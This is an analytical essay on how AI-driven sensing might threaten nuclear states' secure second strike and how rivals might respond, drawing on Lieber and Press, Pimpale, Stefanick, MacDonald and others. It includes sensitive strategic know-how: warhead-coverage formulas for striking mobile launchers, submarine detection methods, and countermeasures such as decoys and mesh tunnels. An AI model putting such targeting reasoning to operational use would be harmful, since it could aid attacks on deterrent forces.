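# How rivals would respond if AI superiority threatened their nuclear second strike

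## Why nuclear states depend on a secure second strike

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survived an enemy's nuclear attack. It is secure if no attack could prevent it. A state with a secure second strike can deter a much stronger opponent, because the opponent would suffer retaliation however well its own attack went. Strategists commonly credit this threat with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

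Much of the world's retaliatory nuclear force survives by hiding. If one country's AI could find its rivals' missile trucks and submarines, those rivals would have to decide what to do while they still had weapons to protect. No state has yet faced that situation, so predictions of the reaction have to rely on Cold War cases, models and conjecture.

A counterforce strike targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. If it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, it is a disarming strike, sometimes called a splendid first strike. A state has nuclear primacy if it could disarm its rivals in this way and they could not do the same to it. An attacker with the more modest aim of damage limitation tries to destroy enough weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation, but accepts that some retaliation will come.

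Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, recall a 2006 exercise in which they took the models that Cold War analysts had used to demonstrate stalemate and applied them to an American first strike on Russia, the hardest case they could pick. In the updated model, the strike could destroy the whole Russian arsenal, so primacy was possible at least on paper. They now prefer the wider term "strategic primacy", since missile defence, submarine hunting, cyber operations and conventional missiles all contribute to the same end. AI would probably contribute mostly through these non-nuclear capabilities. They also concede that many countries, given time and motivation, could make their forces much harder to destroy, and a model of a single strike leaves out such preparations in the years before it.

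### What each state relies on

A state can protect its missiles by burying them in reinforced silos, by moving and hiding them, or by building so many weapons of different kinds that no attack destroys them all. Lieber and Press call these strategies hardening, concealment and redundancy in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), and they argue that hardening has lost most of its value. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo; by 2017 they put the chance at about 90%. At that rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two, provided that the misses were unrelated. States therefore rely more on concealment than they used to, and better sensing and data processing would make hidden weapons easier to find.

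Two kinds of weapon depend on it: mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, and missile submarines, which do the same under water. Navies call a nuclear-powered missile submarine an SSBN. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the nine nuclear states' arsenals as of January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the table, "usable" warheads exclude retired ones, and "deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

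| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 long-range, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775, silo and mobile | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
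| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | None | 4 | None |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 | 3 | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 | None | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 | 5, with cruise missiles | 50 fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Number uncertain | None operational | None listed |

These numbers are less certain than they look. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated for 2026) gives the same usable totals, but the same analysts produced both counts, so the agreement confirms little. They say that the American figure rests on real disclosures and that several of the others are highly uncertain. China's 775 launchers include 300 for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda assign a nuclear role to only a third of those 300.

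The totals also don't show how much of each force could fire on an ordinary day. Britain always has at least one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, so its second strike after a surprise attack could depend on a single submarine. China is thought to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so a mobile launcher that survived an attack would be of little use unless a warhead also survived and crews could bring the two together. The United States has no mobile launchers on its roads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the reason was political, because the American public would not have tolerated nuclear missiles being driven past them.

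### Three ways to lose it

In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, lists three ways a second strike can fail. The attacker can destroy the weapons. It can block the order to fire by disabling nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order a reply. Or it can intercept the missiles after launch.

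Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AI could take the second route by hacking alone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They note that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and that the basic technology dates from the 1940s and 1950s. They do not rule out an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders. They also note that, as far as the public knows, only the American president can order a launch, so an assassination could delay retaliation until officers had established who was next in the chain of command.

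An attacker would likely combine a counterforce strike with missile defence. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and the attacker's defences stop 80% of those launched. If the rival launches all 100, 20 get through. If a counterforce strike has already destroyed 90, only two of the remaining ten do. A defence that would be nearly useless against an intact arsenal can therefore give the attacker substantial protection after a counterforce strike.

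### The all-at-once problem

Searching for missiles and submarines helps an attacker most directly by letting it destroy them, but the attacker has to destroy every weapon. Suppose the rival has $N$ launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability $p$, and assume for now that the outcomes are independent. The chance that none survives is then $p^N$, and the expected number of survivors is $N(1-p)$.

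If an attacker has an independent probability $p = 0.99$ of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and on average one launcher survives. At $p = 0.9$, the chance of destroying them all would be roughly 1 in 38,000. To raise it to 90%, the attacker would need $p$ of about 0.999.

A hundred launchers is a realistic number. China has about 132 for its mobile intercontinental missiles, and at $p = 0.99$ an attacker would have about a 27% chance of destroying them all, without counting the silos and submarines. Each further type of force lowers the attacker's chance of complete success. For example, a 90% chance against each of three separate forces gives a 73% chance against all three. Adding launchers works in the same way. Going from 100 to 200 cuts the attacker's chance from 37% to 13%, which is one reason building more is an obvious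 response.

But this result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false. Launchers of one type share a shape, a heat signature, training routines and radio habits, so whatever reveals one may reveal them all. In the extreme case, a single sensing breakthrough has a 99% chance of exposing every launcher and a 1% chance of exposing none. Each launcher still faces $p = 0.99$, and the average number of survivors is still one. But the chance that no launcher survives is now 99%, because all the survivors come from the 1% of cases in which the method fails. AI worries people who were relaxed about earlier improvements in weapons in large part because software that can recognise one launcher can probably recognise the rest of its type.

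Shared features can also protect all the launchers at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival has a countermeasure, such as a decoy or a jammer, that completely defeats the tracking method. Refining the method then cannot raise the attacker's odds of success above 80%, and a failure leaves a hundred working launchers instead of one or two. The rival has good reason to keep such a countermeasure secret, so the attacker may not know whether the rival has one.

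An attacker would also have to hit every target at once, because the first explosions would alert the remaining crews, who could move or fire. Winter-Levy compares the hunt for submarines to finding every needle in a haystack at the same moment, with no margin for error.

### Whether destroying 90% is worth anything

Because destroying every enemy nuclear weapon in a first strike is so difficult, it matters a great deal what an attacker would gain by destroying only some of them. Winter-Levy takes the assured-retaliation view, in which the prospect of any substantial retaliation is enough to deter an attack. He says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. His figure is high for the submarines now on patrol. Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply 80 to 100 warheads on a fully loaded American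 submarine and only 12 on a Chinese one. This may not weaken his argument much. Each of those 12 probably has a yield of several hundred kilotons, and it is hard to name a dispute over which an American president would knowingly accept a dozen such explosions on American cities.

Lieber and Press instead expect a nuclear war to grow out of a conventional one, in which the weaker side's leaders face prison or death if they lose. Using a few nuclear weapons to force a stalemate might then look like the least bad choice. They note that NATO planned to do this for about three decades, when it thought it would lose a conventional war in Europe. If the other side may fire whatever Washington does, being hit by a tenth of its arsenal is far better than being hit by most of it. Lieber and Press add that strong counterforce weapons might persuade a cornered leader to accept a safe exit instead of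 escalating.

In their Belfer Center brief, they acknowledge that better counterforce may set off arms races and push rivals into deploying their weapons in dangerous ways. They think the race is coming anyway, because modern conventional forces need the same sensors and precision weapons that make counterforce possible.

The two camps are partly addressing different situations. The argument from assured retaliation is most convincing when a leader is deciding in peacetime whether to start a nuclear war, while the argument for damage limitation is stronger once a war is under way and nuclear use already looks likely. The size of the arsenal also matters. A strike that destroyed 90% of the weapons would leave Russia with about 180 of its deployed warheads, China with about 62 from its whole stockpile, and North Korea with six. There is also no public evidence that North Korea has a working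 warhead for a missile that could reach the United States. The case for a partial strike is therefore weakest against Russia, stronger against China, and strongest against North Korea.

A rival has to start protecting its forces well before anyone could be sure of destroying them. If officials in the leading state believe in damage limitation, they might strike in a bad enough war even with $p$ much lower than 0.999.

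### Coercion without a strike

Nuclear primacy would matter even if the state that held it never fired. The conventional theory, which Winter-Levy traces to Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, holds that in a crisis between two states with secure second strikes, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war prevails, and wealth and conventional strength count for less. He gives the example of Russia, where Washington has limited leverage on matters that Russian leaders care enough about, even though the American economy is about 15 times larger. Lieber and Press object that the theory assumes each side can inflict unacceptable damage on the other, which is now in doubt. If that assumption fails, capability starts to decide outcomes again.

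Goldstein and Salib describe an extreme case. If AGI let one state disable every other arsenal, that state could dictate terms to the rest of the world, demand tribute or annex territory without launching anything. This is conjecture, and historians disagree about whether nuclear superiority has won concessions in the past. But a rival would be frightened even if it only thought the leader might try to coerce it.

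A secure second strike has never deterred every war. American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been credible. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a large lead in AI could win wars of this kind more often, even if every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would still protect their own territory and governments.

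### Who the leader would be

Most of this literature assumes that the AI leader is the United States. Lieber and Press modelled an American strike, and Lalwani's test case is a president who hears that an AI system has located all of China's weapons. The assumption is reasonable given American satellites, submarines and precision weapons, but the lead in AI is hard to measure. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described China in 2026 as a global leader in AI alongside the United States, but did not quantify the gap between them.

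Even a precise measure of the gap between the two countries' best models would be a poor guide to the nuclear balance. Perry World House argues that militaries gain an advantage mostly by working a technology into their training, doctrine and routines, which they do slowly. A country could have the better model but lack the sensors to supply it with data, or commanders who trust its output enough to act on it.

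The United States could also be the one under threat. Lieber and Press say that modern counterforce gets its accuracy from widely available technology, within reach of Russia, China, Pakistan and others. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race but kept its second strike, it could still defend its territory but would lose the power to police the globe. It would probably have no way to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example.

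## Finding and hiding mobile missiles and submarines

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it has moved too far. The launcher survives if any step fails. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 77% of the time. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need each step to work about 99.8% of the time.

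The best-known attempt to destroy mobile missiles, in the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. The US-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq and flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that these sorties destroyed a single mobile launcher. Pilots sometimes saw a missile rise and still could not find the truck that had fired it, because the crews drove off within minutes and used decoys. The coalition had few sensors that could watch a road continuously, so its failure is a weak guide to what a country that leads in AI could do. But it shows that aircraft overhead are of little use if they receive a launcher's position a few minutes late.

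### From a sighting to a strike

Satellites have become much better at detection, mainly because they have become cheap. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 cost $200 million each to build and had a resolution of 10 metres, while the SkySats that the American company Planet operates now cost less than $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise that to as many as 30 times a day.

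Even 30 evenly spaced passes would leave gaps of 48 minutes, and ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud or in the dark. Synthetic aperture radar can do both, because it sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes as the satellite moves. In his Substack essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Govind Pimpale makes the most detailed case that an attacker could find hidden nuclear weapons. He estimates that a radar satellite passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, and that the United States and China could each build a constellation with continuous coverage by 2030. The United States plans a 2028 launch for the first satellites of a network to track moving vehicles.

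Space-based radar works in three modes, one of which detects only moving targets and another of which has a narrow field of view, according to a grant proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021). A launcher can therefore evade the moving-target mode by stopping, and the attacker then has to find it again with another mode or sensor. The proposal argues that people who overlook these limits overestimate what the sensors can do.

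AI helps most with identification. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Missile launchers appear in public parades, so a rival can train software to recognize them using photographs and what it knows about their weight and speed.

Software that sounds extremely accurate may still produce too many false alarms. Suppose it flags 99 of 100 dispersed launchers and mistakes only one in 10,000 other heavy vehicles for a launcher. In a country with a million of those other vehicles, it would also flag about 100 of them, so roughly half of its alarms would be false. The attacker would have to check each alarm with another sensor or waste warheads on vehicles that aren't launchers.

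In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects progress in tracking to come from combining many sensors, and doubts that any single one would be enough. Drones, security cameras, phones, hacked computers and informants would each detect a missile launcher briefly. AI would decide where to point the sensors, merge their data and send the result to a weapon. It could also learn where crews usually drive and predict their next stop, though crews could make this much harder by choosing their routes at random.

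Software can shorten the time between a sighting and an order to fire, but it can do little to shorten the missile's flight, which takes about half an hour for most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale thinks a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes by firing on a low trajectory.

### How quickly a position goes stale

These delays matter because a launcher keeps moving after the last sighting. If it drives at speed $v$ for time $t$, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius $vt$. If one warhead destroys any launcher within a distance $r$, the number of warheads the attacker needs to cover the circle is roughly

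$$n = \frac{\pi (vt)^2}{\pi r^2} = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2.$$

A launcher that drives at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after its last sighting. After 15 minutes, the area is only about 310 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, the attacker needs about 64 warheads after an hour but only four after 15 minutes. Faster analysis could therefore help an attacker a great deal, because cutting the delay to a quarter cuts the number of warheads needed to a sixteenth.

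The formula assumes that the launcher can drive across open ground in a straight line in any direction. Real crews mostly need roads, so the true search area is usually smaller. It also assumes that the blasts cover the search area without overlapping, which is impossible with circles. Full coverage would take seven warheads instead of four after 15 minutes, and 80 or more instead of 64 after an hour. The 5 km blast radius is also an assumption, since the real figure depends on the warhead, the terrain and how easily the vehicle tips over.

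Even an attacker whose sensors locate every launcher at the moment of firing would need weapons that arrive quickly or can change their aim in flight. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and the crews start driving immediately, each launcher can get 20 km away, and the formula gives 16 warheads per launcher. Destroying China's 132 or so mobile intercontinental launchers would then take about 2,100 warheads, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed. If the missiles take ten minutes, roughly two warheads per launcher would be enough, or about 260 in total.

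None of this protects launchers that stay in their garrisons. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime and disperse them only in a crisis. In a surprise attack, those launchers would be fixed targets, leaving submarines at sea as the main hidden weapons.

### Whether anyone could track a whole force

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press support their doubts about concealment by modelling the share of North Korea's roads that radar satellites and drones could watch. North Korea is a favourable case for the side searching because it is small and drones can look into it from South Korea or from over the sea. China can keep its launchers much farther inland. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a letter in the same journal, and Lieber and Press replied.

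Thomas MacDonald tested the radar claim in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek* (2021). He simulated several satellite constellations and measured how often each would detect moving launchers. He then planned attacks on an equal and a weaker adversary, in which warheads had to cover the area where each launcher might be. Tracking the launchers required at least 50 satellites and a total budget of a few hundred billion dollars. The launchers' owner could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

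MacDonald's cost estimate may be too high. Fetter and Sankaran put the price of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and they think SpaceX's Starship could lower it to $500. Pimpale believes that a state could build a suitable constellation today without help from AI. But MacDonald's argument about countermeasures doesn't depend on the satellites being expensive, because even ten times as many satellites couldn't see into a tunnel.

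In an earlier study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could continuously follow China's DF-31 launchers if China took fairly simple countermeasures. He also thought the American arsenal was too large for China to count on the launchers surviving. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by striking larger areas, so cutting the attacker's arsenal would help the launchers survive, much as better hiding would.

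### How owners hide launchers

Decoys are the most obvious way to use up an attacker's warheads. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and the attacker needs four warheads for each. If the state adds four decoys per launcher and the attacker can't tell them apart, the attacker needs 2,000 warheads instead of 400. The decoys have to behave like launchers as well as look like them, so the state needs crews to drive them around. A cheap decoy that looks real on camera might not match a launcher's heat or radio traffic, which other sensors can detect.

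Crews can also move in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud, and stay in shelters while a satellite passes. Armies have long used bad weather to hide from optical satellites, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. These tactics work less well against radar and fail entirely once a satellite is always overhead. Pimpale adds that an attacker could launch dummy radar satellites to keep crews in their shelters for longer. Mountains help the crews because radar satellites usually look sideways, so steep slopes can block the radar's view. A constellation that looks from several angles would still see into many valleys.

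Launchers can drive faster without advanced technology. In the half-hour example, increasing their speed from 40 to 60 km/h raises the number of warheads an attacker needs per launcher from 16 to 36.

Covering the roads leads to a longer contest, which Pimpale follows through several rounds:

- The owner builds tunnels of fine metal mesh, which block radar in the way that the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in. Ukraine already uses mesh tunnels against drones.
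- The attacker turns to optical satellites, which can look straight down through the mesh, so the owner adds opaque fabric.
- The attacker launches satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the covers. This would need much more sensitive instruments than exist now.
- The owner seals and ventilates the tunnels, or converts the launchers to run on electricity from a rail.

Mesh blocks phone and satellite-navigation signals, so the owner would probably put it over ordinary highways only in a crisis. Pimpale instead expects a few hundred miles of covered road on remote government land. But a network that short may be too easy to destroy. If a warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, it clears about 10 km of straight road, so an attacker could cover 480 km (about 300 miles) with 48 warheads, without knowing where the launchers were. To absorb 1,000 warheads, the owner would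 need about 10,000 km of covered road, or tunnels strong enough to withstand a blast. Pimpale makes a similar point about the last stage of the contest, which he compares with the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. Simple covers are therefore most useful when they hide short stretches of a much larger road network, so that an attacker loses track of a launcher each time it passes under one.

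Jamming can overwhelm a radar with noise or feed it false echoes. Creating false echoes requires detailed knowledge of the receiver. A jammer also reveals its position by transmitting, so its owner would need decoy jammers.

In a war, the hider could attack the AI leader's satellites. Lalwani suggests that even a temporary gap in coverage would give crews a chance to move unseen. Burdette (2025) reports the conventional view that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage in space. On that view, a network of 50 radar satellites looks fragile, though a leader that could combine images from hundreds of cheap satellites would lose less with each one. The bigger problem is that the leader might take an attack on its satellites as the opening of a nuclear war. The hider might do the same if the leader struck the hider's satellites first.

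Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubts that AI will favour the hunter overall. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he argues that AI may help deception keep pace with sensing and could make war more confusing. A state that works out what an attacker's software looks for can produce decoy vehicles, radio traffic and movements that match. It can also corrupt the examples the software learns from. Winter-Levy describes a version of this for missile defence, in which a rival alters its missile tests because it expects to be watched. A state could do the same with the launchers it parades in public.

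The hunter can counter much of this deception by comparing sensors that are hard to fool at the same time. But it has trouble testing its methods, because it can practise against its own trucks on its own roads but can't check its results against the true locations of the enemy's. If its software finds 95 launchers, the hunter can't tell whether the enemy sent out only 95 or has five more hidden. Geist's argument therefore requires only that deception leave a president unsure whether the list of targets is complete, not that it succeed every time.

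### Finding a submarine

Detection is the difficult step in attacking submarines. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles (about 3.6 km). If a submarine moves slowly, at 10 km/h, the formula gives about eight such weapons for a position that is an hour old, compared with 64 warheads for a mobile missile launcher. An attacker could therefore manage by locating each submarine only occasionally.

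Locating a submarine even occasionally is very hard. Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, so radar can't detect a submerged hull, and only low-frequency sound travels far. American submarines can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Winter-Levy expects AI to help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones.

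Passive sonar detects submarines by the sound of their machinery and propellers. Software can pick out fainter sounds than a human operator could, but the sea is noisy in ways that keep changing, and a more sensitive setting also produces more false alarms. Stefanick (2025) finds in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the range at which passive sonar can detect submarines seems to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines have become so quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because neither crew can hear the other submarine.

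Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also expects only modest progress. He examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, which he calls an evolutionary improvement. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Even Pimpale expects submarines to keep their advantage over sonar, so his argument depends on other detection methods.

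Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the sonar's range at 50 to 100 km. But the pulse also reveals the searching ship, and submarine builders use coatings that absorb much of the sound.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and conventional instruments can detect this from a few hundred metres away. Pimpale reports that China developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could work at 6 km. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a tenfold increase in range requires an instrument a thousand times as sensitive. Even at 6 km, one detector covers about 113 square kilometres, so an attacker would need roughly 88,000 of them to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once. Magnetic detection is much more promising for following a submarine whose rough position the attacker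 already knows.

Satellites could search far larger areas. A moving submarine pushes water aside and leaves a faint pattern on the surface, which radar might pick up. The pattern is strongest when the submarine is shallow or fast, so the crew can weaken it by going deeper and slowing down. Lidar, which uses laser light in place of radio waves, can detect the submarine itself down to about 200 metres, and Pimpale says that China is developing a version that would reach 500 metres. Lidar doesn't work through cloud, and neither lidar nor radar works through the sea ice that Russian submarines often patrol under. An attacker can wait for clear skies, but would need them over every patrol area at the same time.

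Underwater drones could search an area or follow a submarine after another sensor had found it. They are cheaper and faster to build than crewed attack submarines. But batteries limit how long they can follow a submarine, diesel engines are noisy, and a drone can't easily report a position from deep water without giving itself away. The submarine's crew can also lead a suspected follower past friendly ships and sensors that will detect it. The Soviet navy did this to expose American submarines and called it "delousing".

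Geography matters as much as sensors. An attacker can wait for submarines at a choke point, as the United States did between Greenland, Iceland and Britain during the Cold War. To avoid this, Russia and China now keep most of their missile submarines in protected home waters, or bastions, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea. These waters are much smaller than the open ocean and often shallow, which Pimpale thinks makes wakes easier to detect. But an attacker has to search them within range of the owner's aircraft, ships, mines and fixed sensors. If the attacker were the United States, it would also have fewer submarines for the search than it had during the Cold War. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

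### Whether hiding can keep up

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that search is inherently uncertain because noise, jamming and decoys limit what any algorithm can recover from the data. He also argues that most improvements in undersea sensing help the defender first, because a state can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than in waters the enemy controls.

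Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about ordinary technical progress, but objects that AI could speed up one side's research and not the other's. In his mid-2030s scenario, he thinks a country leading in AI could combine satellites, drones and magnetic sensors into a useful search network in two to four years. The attacker might not need to find every submarine if its missile defences could stop the few remaining missiles.

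The disagreement depends on whether the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors and processing at about the same rate, as Stefanick explicitly assumes. If an AI leader got several years ahead, the defender's home advantage would matter less. His argument about noise and physical limits would still hold, because the sea is noisy whether or not a rival has good AI.

Pimpale says the greatest uncertainty in his timetable is whether AI can speed up manufacturing, where much of the important knowledge is unwritten and failures are expensive. Even after a system works in a laboratory, a country would have to build hundreds of satellites or thousands of drones to threaten a whole fleet. His timetable is also one analyst's qualitative judgement, while MacDonald's findings come from simulations and Stefanick's and Sanchez's from detailed technical reviews.

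Winter-Levy and Lalwani extend Stefanick's conclusion to mobile launchers. They argue that states will respond to each improvement in sensing, and that many of the best responses, such as nets, decoys and faster trucks, don't require technology as advanced as the attacker's. They also stress that an attacker can't rehearse destroying every submarine and launcher at once. But they accept that there could be windows of vulnerability, when a state's countermeasures haven't caught up and an attacker could destroy its forces. Lalwani says that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves extremely quickly, could change their conclusion. The long-term outlook is less certain in an analysis published by the Hoover Institution, which suggests that underwater drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s.

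On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument about submarines in the open ocean. Mobile missile launchers are easier to see, so their safety depends more on whether their owner reacts in time. The owner would normally notice a rival putting up a large constellation of radar satellites. Pimpale therefore emphasizes secrecy and suggests that the United States could adapt Starlink communications satellites to receive radar echoes. The satellites would still need a powerful source of radar pulses, which the other side might notice.

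### What hiding takes and what it risks

Hiding measures take anywhere from weeks to most of a decade. The times below for road covers, decoys, jammers and new submarines are Pimpale's rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh and fabric over remote roads | Weeks to months | Materials and land | Launchers end up on routes the attacker can map |
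| Decoy launchers and jammers | A few months | Vehicles, equipment and crews | Jammers give away their positions |
| Sealed or electric tunnels | No published estimate, but a major construction project | Very high | A mobile force becomes a fixed target |
| Regular dispersal of launchers | Short if crews and warheads are ready | Fuel, wear and guards | Accidents, theft and enemy alarm |
| Stronger protection of home waters | Short for existing ships, longer for new sensors | Ships and aircraft lost to other missions | Ordinary naval fighting may threaten missile submarines |
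| A new class of submarine | Five to seven years at best | Very high | Older submarines stay exposed in the meantime |

By these estimates, states with mobile missiles are in a fairly good position, because they could cover roads and build decoys faster than a rival could launch a satellite constellation. States with missile submarines have less time to respond. If Pimpale is right that a search network takes two to four years, a state that began designing a new submarine when its rival began the network could still be exposed for one to five years, because the submarine takes five to seven. A state that waited for proof that the network worked would be exposed for at least those five to seven years. Until the new submarine was ready, either state would have to protect its existing ones with decoys, naval escorts and changes to patrols.

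Stefanick notes that every ship or attack submarine guarding a bastion is unavailable for other wartime missions, and he expects China and Russia to look to mines, seabed sensors and drones for cheaper protection. Bastions also put missile submarines close to conventional targets. If American forces hunted Chinese attack submarines in the same waters, they could accidentally threaten or sink a missile submarine, and Beijing might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

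Dispersing launchers carries the most immediate risk of war. Bracken says no country has ever sent out its whole mobile missile force, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was supposed to survive. An opponent would see the launchers leave their bases and might not know whether the crews were hiding or preparing to fire. If it could still track them, it might strike before they got far. A government might also disperse its launchers to show it was willing to risk war, which would make its intentions even harder to judge.

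Regular dispersal in peacetime would look less alarming because the other side would get used to it, but it would mean moving nuclear weapons by road for years. China is thought to keep most of its warheads away from its launchers, so it would also have to give many more crews a usable weapon. More drivers, guards and technicians would know where the launchers were going. Bracken regards insiders as a serious threat to mobile forces, since an agent or saboteur could reveal a launcher's position or interfere with its communications and locks.

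Hiding well also makes a force harder to control. A crew that avoids transmitting can still receive orders, but its headquarters gets fewer confirmations that the crew is safe and still controls its missile. Submarines have a further problem because the very-low-frequency radio that carries launch orders reaches only tens of metres below the surface, while a submarine would have to go deeper than 200 metres to escape current lidar. It can trail an antenna closer to the surface, but the antenna may limit its speed and depth and could itself be detected.

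## What rivals would know and believe about the threat

A government can only respond to a threat it knows about or suspects. Before it pays to cover roads or redesign submarines, someone has to persuade it that the AI leader can find its weapons or will soon be able to. A rival would have years of notice of some of the leader's advances, but might get no warning of others.

### Visible and hidden advances

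New hardware is hard to hide. Following missile launchers would take dozens of satellites, which governments and even amateurs track. Missile interceptors need test flights, and seabed sensors need ships to lay them. A rival would usually know that the equipment was coming, though it might misjudge how well the equipment works.

Better processing of data that the leader already collects leaves almost no trace. Suppose satellites pass over a launcher every 48 minutes and the leader's software recognises it on 30% of passes. Sightings would be 160 minutes apart on average. If new software recognised it on 90% of passes, the gap would fall to about 53 minutes. Sightings would be a third as old, so the leader would need roughly a ninth as many warheads to attack the launcher. A rival watching the satellites would see no change, because their orbits would be the same as before.

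Software can also make old data newly useful. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe how American intelligence could track mobile missiles by mapping their habits. Only certain roads can take a vehicle of more than 100 tons, for example, and an intercepted report that a crew has reached a numbered site helps an analyst who knows where that site is. They stress that this mapping takes time. But an AI leader may already hold years of stored images and intercepts, which software could search quickly. A rival that changed its crews' routines today would protect only their future movements. Its garrisons, tunnels and prepared launch sites would still be where the old data show them.

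A rival might learn of a hidden advance from a spy, or by noticing that the leader's attack submarines kept turning up near the rival's missile submarines. It could also run its own AI on satellite photographs of its launchers. Unlike the attacker, it knows where every launcher is, so it can check how many the software finds. If its software finds 60 out of 100, the leader's better software can probably find at least 60 from the same images, but the rival wouldn't know how many more.

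Vulnerability is even harder to judge at sea. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press could show how vulnerable Soviet submarines had been, but because of secrecy they could only show how vulnerable modern ones might be. A rival's navy has better data than academics do, but mostly about its own submarines. To know whether they are safe, it also needs to know how good the other side's sonar is.

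The leader has reasons both to reveal its capabilities and to hide them. It can't coerce anyone with a capability that nobody knows about, but revealing that it can track launchers would warn their crews to change their methods. A tracking method that is easy to defeat once known is therefore worth more as a secret, so a rival may learn last about the weaknesses it could fix most easily.

### When a window opens

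Whether a rival's forces are exposed, and for how long, depends on three delays. Suppose the leader needs $L$ years to turn an idea into a working capability, the rival notices $D$ years after the work starts, and its countermeasure then takes $A$ years. The window of vulnerability lasts

$$W = \max(0,\; D + A - L).$$

Suppose the leader needs four years to build a satellite constellation for tracking, and the rival notices after one year and can counter it in six months by covering roads. The covers are ready two and a half years before the constellation, so the rival is never exposed. Suppose instead that the leader gets the same tracking ability from software that takes six months to develop, and the rival finds out three years after work begins. The countermeasure still takes six months, but the rival is exposed for three years. These numbers are only meant to illustrate why good intelligence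 can matter more to the rival than fast engineering.

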